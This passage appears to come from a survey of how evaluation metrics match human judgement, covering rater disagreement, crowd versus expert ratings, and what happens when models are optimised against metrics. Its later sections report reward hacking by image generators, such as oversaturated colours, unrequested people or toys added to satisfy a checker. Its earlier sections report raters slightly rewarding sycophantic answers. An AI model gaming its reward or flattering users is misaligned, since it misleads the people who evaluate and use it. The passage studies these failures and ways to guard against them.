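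However, PersonaJudge was not significantly better than always predicting each person's most frequent label, which requires no language model. He et al. point out that it sometimes predicted a person's answer correctly when that person disagreed with the majority. This happened about 36% of the time on both tasks, compared with 33% for a random guess among three labels. They didn't ask anyone to judge the same replies twice, so nobody knows how accurate a perfect imitation could be.

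The most stable personal trait found among the ten annotators who did both tasks was how often each chose "neutral". This rate had a correlation of 0.73 between the tasks, while the model's accuracy in imitating each annotator had a correlation of only 0.18.

### The HUMAINE study

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports a much larger study of disagreement. Prolific sells access to human raters, so it has a commercial interest in showing that software can't replace them. By June 2026, 23,707 people in the UK and US had compared 51 models. Each person talked to two unnamed models about a topic of their choice, compared them on four qualities, such as task performance and communication style, and then chose an overall winner or a tie. They chose a winner in 50,769 cases.

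Prolific tried to predict these choices from the conversations, using features such as length, hedging, flattery and an LLM judge's quality scores. Accuracy reached only about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Having an LLM judge read both conversations side by side, with or without the rater's earlier explanations, changed accuracy by only about a percentage point. Searching for hidden groups of raters with different preferences didn't help. The predictors did well when one model was clearly better but badly when the two were close. Prolific doesn't release the conversations, so outside researchers can't check whether a better predictor would get past 66%.

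The remaining 34% could be noise, or it could reflect stable preferences that the predictors miss. Prolific plans to have the same people judge the same comparisons twice, and says it can't tell which explanation is right until then. If every rater had a 66% chance of choosing the likelier winner, two independent choices would match 0.66² + 0.34² = 55% of the time. If instead 32% of choices were certain and the rest were coin flips, the best possible accuracy would still be 66%, but repeated choices would match 66% of the time. So if 66% is the best any predictor can do, raters should repeat their choices between 55% and 66% of the time. A higher rate would mean that the predictors are missing something.

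*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) ran a small test of this kind on a different task. Ten people compared chatbot responses, then compared the same ones again three days later. When they had first called one response "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases, or 74%. When they had called it "slightly better", they preferred it again 59% of the time. This suggests that close choices are very noisy, but ten people are too few to settle the question for HUMAINE.

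Prolific also argues that 66% is a natural limit because a single factor, roughly an overall liking for one model, explains 65% of the variance in raters' five answers. Prolific thinks this match is probably not a coincidence, but it may well be, since the 65% measures how closely a rater's answers agree with one another, on a scale that starts at zero, whereas the 66% is an accuracy, and guessing already gives 50%.

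### Why weak demographic effects can still change a ranking

Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of the variation in how people judge, such as how much they write in their comments and whether their scores on separate qualities match their overall choice. This figure doesn't directly measure which model people prefer, although Prolific also says that demographics are a poor guide to any one person's vote.

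Yet rankings differ noticeably between groups. The DeepSeek models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher in the UK. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports an earlier analysis of 28 models. In that analysis, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among UK users aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55.

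Both findings can be true because predicting one vote is much harder than measuring an average. Suppose 55% of Americans and 45% of Britons prefer model A to model B, with equal numbers of each. A single vote has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the difference between countries accounts for 0.05² = 0.0025 of this, or 1%. Knowing a voter's country raises the accuracy of a prediction only from 50% to 55%. But with 2,500 voters in each country, the ten-point gap is seven times its standard error, so A reliably ranks above B in the US and below it in the UK. In the middle of the leaderboard, where many models are nearly tied, a small difference like this can move a model several places.

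To estimate group preferences, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model. Model A's advantage over model B with a particular rater is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

Here θ is a model's overall score, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. If A leads by 0.1 overall but its adjustments for a group of raters are 0.3 lower than B's, then η = 0.1 − 0.17 = −0.07, and that group slightly prefers B. The method estimates all the groups together and pulls poorly supported adjustments towards zero, so a few odd votes don't create a large difference. The researchers weight the groups by their share of the census population to get the main ranking. That ranking represents UK and US adults better than one based on a website's self-selected visitors would, but it is still an average and doesn't cover other countries.

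Personal history was more useful for predicting whether someone would call a tie. Given a random tie and a random decisive vote, Prolific's predictor told them apart 56% of the time without the rater's history and 65% to 70% with it. This agrees with the PersonaJudge result that people differ consistently in how readily they choose "neutral". Many pairwise methods drop ties, and so discard one of the few individual differences that researchers can predict.

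### Flattery in pooled votes

HUMAINE also shows how pooling can exaggerate what people seem to want. An LLM judge scored each conversation for sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement with the user. When one model was more sycophantic than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of winning were 1.33 times as high, which would raise an even chance of winning to 57%.

Part of this association comes from differences between the models. Suppose model A beats model B 70% of the time because it gives better advice, and A also flatters more. The flattering answer then wins 70% of the votes even if nobody cares about flattery. To remove this effect, Prolific added a Bradley–Terry score for each model's strength, so that the analysis compares more and less flattering conversations between equally matched models. The odds ratio fell to 1.12, which would raise a 50% chance of winning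 to 53%.

Prolific attributes the ratio's fall after the correction to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but it seems that such models would make it rise instead. Weak models lose more often, so their flattery should lower the pooled ratio before the correction. The ratio would fall after the correction if the models that usually win were also, on balance, more sycophantic by this measure.

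Bradley–Terry scores use a logarithmic scale, so an odds ratio of 1.33 adds ln 1.33 = 0.29 to an answer's score, and a ratio of 1.12 adds 0.11. A metric that learned the association in the pooled votes would therefore reward flattery about two and a half times as much as people do. A good metric might avoid some of this excess by recognising the better advice that made model A win. Developers could also include each model's strength during training, as Prolific did in its analysis, and remove that term afterwards.

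Neither remedy would remove the remaining 0.11, because people do choose flattering answers slightly more often. Achieving the user's goal had a larger effect, with an odds ratio of 1.28 after the same correction, and longer answers had no advantage. When Prolific removed the effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence from its leaderboard, the new ranking correlated at 0.99 with the old one. A bias this small hardly affects a comparison of existing models, but it could matter more if developers used the metric to train new ones.

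### Predicting the spread of judgements

A metric could also predict what share of raters would give each score. For the 100-word answer at the start of this section, it would predict that half the users would give 90 and half would give 20, which is more useful than an average of 55. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained LLM judges to do this by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence

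KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of people who gave judgement i and qᵢ is the share the judge predicts. If people split 60 to 40 and the judge predicts 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.31. If it predicts 60 to 40, the divergence is zero.

Chen and colleagues compared this with training on the most common judgement alone. With the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the divergence fell from 0.74 to 0.23 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 0.83 to 0.68 on comparisons of chatbot answers. Accuracy at predicting the most common judgement changed by less than one point on either test. The main obstacle is that most datasets contain only one judgement per item.

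In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) learned a small correction to the judge's internal activity at one layer, leaving its settings unchanged. Over 14 benchmarks, the average distance between the predicted and actual spreads of ratings fell from 0.565 to 0.352, on a scale from 0 to about 0.83. The best method that adjusted only the judge's output reached 0.377. The correction also improved predictions of average scores, raising the mean rank correlation from 0.449 to 0.579, so a developer who only wants averages may also gain from training on the separate ratings. But the method needs human ratings for each criterion, transfers poorly from one benchmark to another, and doesn't work on models that developers can reach only through a company's interface.

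For pairwise votes, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits several reward functions that together match the split among raters. In the example about answer length, one function could score short answers higher and another could score long ones higher, each with half the weight. The method doesn't require data on who cast which vote. However, indifferent raters choosing at random would also split 50 to 50, so matching the votes doesn't prove that one group prefers short answers and another prefers long ones.

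Some evidence suggests that predicted spreads reflect real disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its predicted scores form several separate peaks more often when human raters disagree more. Reasoning models may be worse at predicting disagreement, though. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On items that strongly divided people, the reasoning models predicted the split better in only 18% of comparisons. This may be because their training rewards a single correct answer, but newer models could behave differently.

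The main objection to predicting the spread of ratings is that some of it may not reflect differences of opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A metric trained to match the spread would treat these scores as three different views. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 reflected no real preference. They chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the share among all ratings must be lower. In the same dataset, when one person rated two near-identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points about 20% of the time.

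Small samples of raters can also hide disagreement. If a population is evenly divided between two answers, three randomly chosen raters will still all agree a quarter of the time. Asking more raters about each item reduces this error.

Removing inconsistent raters can change whose judgement the metric learns. In a dataset of harmfulness ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency. But someone who rates almost everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent, so this filter may also remove people who sincerely hold more permissive views.

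## When does a metric misjudge ordinary material?

A metric learns any mistake that most of its raters share. Even if the raters were right, it can fail on material unlike anything they judged. Both problems arise without anyone trying to raise the score.

### Confident answers and factual errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many mistakes people find in it. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowd workers marked errors, and separate groups rated the answers' overall quality and their tone. The study collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked about 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows how many answers each group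 judged to contain a factual error, excluding answers that refused the request.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd found less than a third as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the researchers found about twice as many in assertive answers as in cautious ones. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

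The researchers knew what effect they expected. Each percentage comes from at most 60 answers, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance. The models are from 2023, so the error rates are out of date. The tendency to trust a confident tone may well have persisted, but only a test with current models could show how strong it is now.

The usual quality checks wouldn't have caught this problem. Raters in a related experiment in the same paper were paying attention, since more than 97% of the time they gave a lower score to an answer written for a different request. They also agreed fairly well about which answers had factual errors. The instructions told them to look facts up, but they were paid 60p for each pair of answers and typically earned more than £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes on a pair. Many probably relied on their impressions. They even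 marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

A metric that perfectly predicted the crowd's marks would give an assertive answer a 97.8% chance of being free of factual errors and a cautious one 92.9%. By the researchers' count, only 75.4% of assertive answers and 87.5% of cautious ones were free of them. Overall ratings were also a weak guide to accuracy, since factual errors lowered them much less than refusals did. A metric can learn to reward an appealing manner more than the content deserves, as with flattery in the HUMAINE votes.

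### Crowd workers compared with experts

In WMT's 2020 contest, crowd workers compared Chinese–English translations with a reference and scored a professional human translation below all eight of the machine systems that Freitag and colleagues later re-examined. When professional translators marked errors under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the human translation lost 3.62 points per segment and the best machine system lost 5.03.

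The difference could have come from the protocol, so Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professionals use the same seven-point scale. The professionals ranked both human translations above every machine. The crowd workers ranked one of them second and the other seventh out of ten. This suggests that expertise matters, although each segment also had three ratings from professionals and only one from crowd workers.

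One of the human English–German translations was a deliberately free paraphrase. WMT's raters, here a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last of ten, while the MQM raters ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues say this supports the view that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

Some metrics agreed with the experts better than WMT's own raters did. For machine systems alone, Kendall's tau between WMT's human ranking and the experts' MQM ranking works out at 0.33 for English–German and 0.29 for Chinese–English, while the contest's metrics averaged 0.64 and 0.44. These figures are rough because they come from only seven and eight systems. When the researchers added the human translations, the metrics' averages fell to 0.12 and 0.16, so the metrics were no better than the crowd at ranking the human translations,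 which were better, above the machine ones.

A metric scored against crowd ratings can be penalized for being right when the crowd is wrong. Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of translations and the crowd agrees with them on 60. A metric that agrees with the experts on 80 pairs, and makes its mistakes independently of the crowd's, will match the crowd on only about 56. A metric that copies the crowd will match it on all 100 but be right on only 60. The 2020 results are a real example, because switching from WMT's ratings to MQM completely changed the ranking of the metrics.

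Crowd judgements are a good standard for what ordinary people notice, as with LPIPS, but a poor one when a correct judgement requires checking facts or understanding a second language.

Some metrics still reward literal translation. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) compared unaided machine translations of memes in Russian–English subtitles with ones produced using an analysis of each meme. The versions based on the analysis did better in human evaluation, but three neural metrics tended to rank them among the worst and the unaided versions among the best, because the metrics gave higher scores to wording close to the Russian. The metrics had no reference translation to compare with, and the study doesn't show whether they learned to do this from raters.

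### Unfamiliar subjects

WMT draws its test material from similar sources each year, especially news, so a trained metric may do well there because it was trained on similar texts. For *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected about 25,000 expert judgements of translated medical abstracts in 11 language pairs. They couldn't simply compare a metric's correlation with human judgement on the two kinds of text, because the translations differed in quality. In the medical data, 72% of segments had no errors, compared with 45% in WMT's data.

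They therefore measured each metric's lead over simple formulas such as BLEU and chrF, which aren't trained on texts from any subject. For metrics trained on human judgements, the lead was much smaller on medical texts. The lead didn't shrink in this way for BERTScore, which compares word meanings without such training. Even so, COMET, a trained metric, agreed most closely with people on medical texts.

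That method assumes that the simple formulas work equally well on every subject. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) instead measured how well people agree. They collected 18,800 error annotations in three language pairs, covering news and two technical subjects that the metrics had not been trained on. Earlier studies had often changed the raters or the translation systems along with the subject. In this study, the same people annotated all three subjects in a given language pair, and the same six systems produced the translations.

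Much of the metrics' apparent robustness on technical texts disappeared when Schmidt and colleagues took the variation between human annotations into account. Before that, segment-level agreement had been as high as 0.69. On chemical texts, the metrics' agreement with people was between 0.78 and 0.83, compared with 0.96 among people.

The comparison matters because agreement depends on the rater's errors as well as the metric's. Suppose a metric's correlation with true quality is 0.93 on news and 0.68 on chemistry, while a single rater's is 0.70 on news and 0.95 on chemistry. If their errors are independent, the correlation between metric and rater is the product of these two correlations, which is 0.65 for both subjects. The metric looks equally good on both, although it is much worse on chemistry. Two raters would correlate at 0.49 on news and 0.90 on chemistry, which shows how much better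 a metric could do on the chemistry texts.

In one task of WMT's 2025 contest, automatic systems had to mark the errors in a translation, and Lavie and colleagues measured how much their marks overlapped with a human rater's. For English–Japanese, the best system scored 10% and a second human rater scored 12%. For English–Maasai, the best system scored 35% and a second human rater scored 93%. The system's score was therefore lower for Japanese but much closer to human agreement, because people hardly agreed about the errors in Japanese. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also found on the 2025 data that, averaged over all the language pairs, two people's marks overlapped significantly more than a person's and a language model's.

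### Faults that ordinary tests rarely contain

A metric can agree with people on average and still miss a particular kind of error. For the 2025 contest, several research teams built challenge sets, which are collections of examples designed to expose such weaknesses. Lavie and colleagues describe four of them:

- CoDrift has 3,326 items in which a translation starts faithfully and then continues with fluent but irrelevant text. Reference-free metrics, including CometKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy, often gave these translations high scores.
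- GAMBIT+ tests gender bias in 33 language pairs. The source text doesn't give a worker's gender, and each pair of translations differs only in whether the worker is a man or a woman, so both should get nearly the same score.
- SSA-MTE contains 12,768 human scores for translations in 11 language pairs involving African languages. Most metrics had a rank correlation below 0.4 with these scores, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa correlations fell to around 0.1. The simple formula chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained entrant.
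- MSLC25 covers poor translations and unusual cases, such as empty text and output in the wrong language. Some metrics gave the empty texts unexpected scores.

On GAMBIT+, every metric analysed gave the masculine and feminine versions scores that differed by a statistically significant amount. With more than 8,500 source texts per language pair, even a small gap can be significant, so its size matters more. On a normalised scale, the gap was below 4% for some metrics and above 100% for one. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine one higher for nurses, midwives and cleaners.

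*Hy-MT3* reproduces WMT26 results in which LLM judges lead. Those results don't show whether LLM judges would also do better on these challenge sets, because an average over ordinary translations can hide a rare fault.

Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on a language that hardly appears in their training data in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* Experts identified errors that would mislead scholars, such as calling a duke a king. The researchers then made 1,031 pairs of translations that differed by one such error, and another 334 that differed by a harmless change. The table shows how much selected changes lowered each metric's score, standardised within that metric. All four metrics had a reference translation. GEMBA is an LLM judge that uses a GPT model.

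| Change | MetricX-24 | COMET-22 | GEMBA | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Chinese instead of English | −1.27 | 2.08 | 1.06 | 2.55 |
| Wrong pronoun | 1.13 | 0.04 | 0.34 | −0.32 |
| Missing subject | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Wrong word | 0.28 | −0.17 | 0.87 | −0.36 |
| Wrong title | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.19 | −0.33 |
| Harmless: name added in Chinese characters | −0.31 | −0.49 | −0.73 | −0.35 |
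| Harmless: sentence divided differently | −0.56 | −0.67 | −0.74 | −0.42 |

Standardising subtracts the metric's average change, so a negative number for an error shows only that the score fell by less than usual. Quinjica and colleagues take such a number to mean that the metric prefers the faulty translation, but the score may still have fallen. Comparing an error with the harmless changes in the same column is safer. COMET-22 gave almost the same number for a wrong title as for a name added in Chinese characters, and chrF's number for a wrong word was close to its numbers for both harmless changes.

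The researchers consider MetricX-24 the best metric overall, and it was very sensitive to wrong pronouns. Yet it penalised a translation into the wrong language less than it penalised harmless edits. Anyone relying on it would need a separate program to check that translations are in the right language.

### Good translations and poor ones

A metric's accuracy also depends on how good the outputs are. Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, damaged translations in small ways, such as dropping a word or swapping two, and counted how often each metric scored the original higher. They used the same calculation as the sensitivity test in AutoMetrics, but did it separately for each translation system and each quality level.

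Accuracy was low for poor translations and rose almost steadily as quality improved. It also varied significantly between systems for every translation metric, and the ranking of the metrics changed. A user who relies on average accuracy can therefore choose the wrong metric. In one invented example, metric A is right 90% of the time in two settings and 30% in a third, while metric C is right 30%, 30% and 90% of the time. A has the higher average, 70% against 50%, but someone who works only in the third setting should choose C.

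Part of the pattern may come from the test itself. Dropping a word from a good translation almost certainly makes it worse, but dropping one from a garbled translation may make no difference, in which case the metric isn't wrong to score both versions alike. The results also don't show that metrics can reliably choose between two good translations, because those may differ subtly, whereas each test pair contained a deliberate fault.

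### How to check a metric on new material

Suppose a drug company wants to use a metric to compare translations of patient leaflets. It could first have two medical translators independently judge the same 200 pairs of translations from the systems it is considering. If the metric agrees with one translator on 75% of pairs, the margin of error is about six percentage points. Whether 75% is good depends on how often the translators agree with each other. If they agree on 78%, the metric matches that translator nearly as often as the other translator does, but if they agree on 95%, it is missing a lot that people can see.

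The company should also calculate the results separately for each system and for good and poor translations. Running chrF on the same pairs would show whether the trained metric is any better, which it may not be for languages with little training data.

Two hundred ordinary pairs may contain no dangerous errors, so the next step is to create some. The company could take good translations and change "twice a day" to "once a day", remove a warning, add an irrelevant paragraph or leave the text in the original language. It also needs harmless edits for comparison, such as "two times a day" for "twice a day". If the wrong dose lowers the score by one point and the harmless rewording by three, the metric isn't suitable for catching dosage errors, even if it ranks systems well. An expert should check the edits first. In the classical Chinese study, two trained reviewers gave the same verdict on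 only 67% of the edited examples they checked.

If the metric fails, the company may be able to retrain it on its own material. When Zouhar and colleagues added 1,000 medical judgements to COMET's training data, its correlation with human scores (tau) on medical texts rose from 0.287 to 0.313. With 6,000 judgements it reached 0.328, so the first 1,000 produced more than half of the improvement.

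## What happens when a system is optimised to score well?

At least some of a metric's errors on ordinary outputs cancel out on average. They no longer do once a system searches for high scores, because the search favours outputs that the metric overrates.

### Picking the best of n outputs

The simplest search is to generate n outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that

score = quality + error

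Quality averages 50 points and error averages zero. They are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71, so this is a fairly good metric.

The scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, and the highest of n scores is expected to be 50 + 14.1mₙ, where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for ten draws). Quality and error have the same standard deviation, so each accounts for half of the excess over 50. The last column differs only in assuming that one output in 1,000 has a flaw that raises its score to 120, although its true quality is 20.

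| n | Score of chosen output | Its error | Its quality | Its quality if 1 in 1,000 is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 71.8 | 10.9 | 60.9 | 60.5 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 63.2 |
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 22.9 | 72.9 | 39.5 |

As the search grows, a metric without the flaw overstates quality by more, but the outputs it selects still improve. If the metric has the flaw, quality rises at first and then falls, because a set of 1,000 outputs has a 63% chance of containing at least one flawed output, which the metric scores highest. A developer who tested the metric on 200 ordinary outputs would see no flawed output 82% of the time, and the metric would then look as good as one without the flaw.

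Training a system to score well on a metric can do more damage than using the metric to pick the best of its outputs. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, then repeats the process on the new outputs, so a rare flaw that scores well can become common. Moderate optimisation may still help, as it did for the airline agent in AutoMetrics.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in language models. Asking people to judge every output would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised a language model against these, and scored the results with the large one.

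They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its new and old outputs. The gain in true reward, R, followed two curves:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. A larger α makes the initial improvement faster, and a larger β makes the errors outweigh it sooner. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, and returns to zero at d = 5. For best of n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 outputs give d = 2.4, just short of the peak. Returning to zero would take about 200 billion outputs. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own scored outputs, can keep moving away from the original model without generating so many outputs.

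The large model made these curves easy to measure, but it was itself a reward model. Any mistake it shared with the smaller ones counted as true quality, so people might have noticed a decline sooner than the curves show.

### What image generators learned to do

More recently, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained the open image generator FLUX.1-dev to score well on HPSv2, a metric fitted to people's choices between images. The score kept rising, but at around training step 160 the colours became extreme and oversaturated. When they used another metric, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. The researchers showed both failures with sample images and didn't ask raters to judge the decline.

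Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, asked another generator for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the image still got a high score. This is a single example that the researchers chose.

In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that their own reward model also tended to give higher scores to images containing people. Their generator also drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt didn't specify a style, as they showed with examples from step 780. Again, no raters judged the final images. Instead, they tracked quality with PickScore, another metric trained on human preferences, which rose with the reward at first but later stalled or fell.

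*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the generator Janus-Pro, each trained with a different reward. The first used HPS, the preference metric. The second used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. The third used ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and the fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

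Using HPS as the reward produced vivid, oversaturated images with less accurate content. Grounding DINO and ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, while scores for visual appeal fell. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier improvements, but the colours were still too strong. Under all four rewards, some images had structural faults such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs or a human body with a bear's head.

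The rewards could hardly detect these faults. On 202 human-labelled pairs of one sound and one faulty image, HPS scored the sound image higher 53% of the time. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. This explains why training didn't remove the faults, but doesn't prove that training caused them.

Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o and two fine-tuned LLM judges, rather than people, to evaluate the final images. GPT-4o's realism score for the larger Janus-Pro fell from 0.55 to 0.47 after training on HPS, which supports their account. The smaller version's score rose from 0.36 to 0.45. Either HPS training improved the weaker generator overall despite the garish colours, or GPT-4o also scored those colours too highly.

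### Translation systems tuned to metrics

Developers of translation systems also optimise for metrics, for example by generating many translations and keeping the one with the highest score. This can distort tests of the metrics. At WMT25, chrF ranked systems better than COMET-22 did, but its lead shrank when Lavie and colleagues left out systems that may have been tuned to metrics. COMET-22's agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely changed.

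If the remaining systems had simply been easier to rank, chrF should have improved too. More likely, COMET-22 overrated systems tuned to it or to similar metrics. Because chrF is an untrained formula, it probably shares few errors with trained metrics.

The choice of systems may have made the problem worse. The organisers used automatic metrics to help decide which systems' translations people would evaluate. Systems with inflated scores were therefore more likely to be included, so the metrics were tested on more of the systems they overrated. Tuned systems may also differ from the rest in other ways, so the analysis doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

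### Comparing images instead of scoring them

Wang and colleagues blame the collapse of their images partly on the way training uses scores. In their set-up, called GRPO, the generator makes a group of images for one prompt. Each image with score rᵢ gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A difference that nobody could see therefore affects training as much as an obvious one.

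Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A model compares every pair of images in the group, and an image's win rate is the share of the others that it beats. The researchers argue that win rates are more spread out than scores, so small differences are no longer amplified.

That can't be the full explanation, because the method still divides by the standard deviation. Four images in a clear order have win rates of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, which again give advantages from −1.34 to 1.34, however similar the images are. Win rates do limit the influence of an outlier. In a group of eight, the size used in the experiment, an image whose raw score is far above seven equal ones has an advantage of 2.65. With win rates, the winner of a clear ranking gets only 1.53, so an image that exploits a flaw in the metric gains less from a very high score.

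The researchers also converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, to separate the effect of win rates from that of a better judge. The table compares the trained generators. UniGenBench uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images meet specific requirements, and GenEval uses automatic checks of objects, colours and positions. PickScore and ImageReward are preference metrics that weren't used in training.

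| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward, win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

Changing scores to win rates added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and changing to a model that compares images directly added another 5.1. Most of the measured gain therefore came from the new model, but in the sample images, win rates alone removed much of the drift towards dark images. The extra comparisons raised the time spent computing rewards from three to seven seconds per training step.

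Five annotators checked 400 of UniGenBench's requirements, and Gemini agreed with the majority 83% of the time. The test did not measure whether people preferred Pref-GRPO's images.

### Written criteria

A single preference score lets an attractive style make up for missing content. AutoRubric-T2I, by Kao and colleagues, instead makes the reward a weighted sum of scores on written criteria, or rubrics. Each score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image meets a criterion. The weights come from 256 pairs of images with known human preferences. As in AutoMetrics, a language model proposes the criteria. A logistic regression drops the ones that add little, and the language model then proposes new ones based on pairs that the remaining criteria rank wrongly.

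Suppose the reward gives requested objects a weight of 2, the absence of prominent additions a weight of 1 and attractive lighting a weight of 0.5. A beautifully lit image with an unwanted cook might score 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9, for a reward of 1.75. A plainer image without the cook might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, for a reward of 3.0. Good lighting can add at most half a point, so it can't make up for adding the cook.

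On the short prompts of UniGenBench++, a later version of UniGenBench, the original generator scored 61.0. Training on HPSv3 reduced this to 58.8, while training on the rubrics raised it to 62.7. Training on rubrics from an older method, AutoRule, raised it to 62.1, so most of the benefit seems to come from having written criteria at all.

This study did have 30 annotators compare the final images. For each of 20 prompts, they saw four images, one from the original generator and one each from versions trained on a preference metric, on AutoRule and on AutoRubric-T2I. They chose the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The reported margin of error is about four points, which is what 600 independent choices would give. The uncertainty about how people would judge images for other prompts is larger, because the study used only 20.

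Generators can exploit written criteria too. Ban and colleagues tested a reward that combined human preference with a checklist of the prompt's contents. One prompt specified that children's toys should appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The trained generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table, apparently because a solid toy is easier for the checking model to recognise. When Ban and colleagues trained the generator on the checklist alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose its images over the original generator's only 36.6% of the time.

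### Penalties for known exploits

Ban and colleagues therefore combined several rewards. They added the preference score from their Arena reward model, trained on millions of visitors' votes, to the checklist score. For prompts that call for strict adherence, they also added a score for leaving out unrequested content. They put all the scores on a common scale so that none would dominate just because its numbers were larger.

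After training a generator on this reward, they examined 205 of its failures and found two recurring exploits. It added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made images photorealistic when the prompt asked for another style. They then wrote detectors for both faults and trained a second generator with a veto. If z is an image's preference score, relative to an average of zero, the reward uses

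z if no fault is found, and the smaller of z and 0 if one is found

Suppose an image has a preference score of 1.2 and a checklist score of 0.5. Its reward is normally 1.7, but a detected fault reduces it to 0.5. An image without the fault gets no bonus. The researchers compared this with adding a score for passing the detectors, which gives the generator another target to exploit.

Gemini preferred the veto-trained generator's images to the original's 63.5% of the time, compared with 52.6% when the researchers added the detector score instead. The veto was clearly the better way to use the detectors, but the generator trained without any detectors won 64.2% of the time, so this test doesn't show that using them helped. Averaging the learned settings of the veto generator and the one without detectors raised the win rate to 66.0%. These figures are probably a little too high, because the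 researchers tested five stages of each training run and reported the best.

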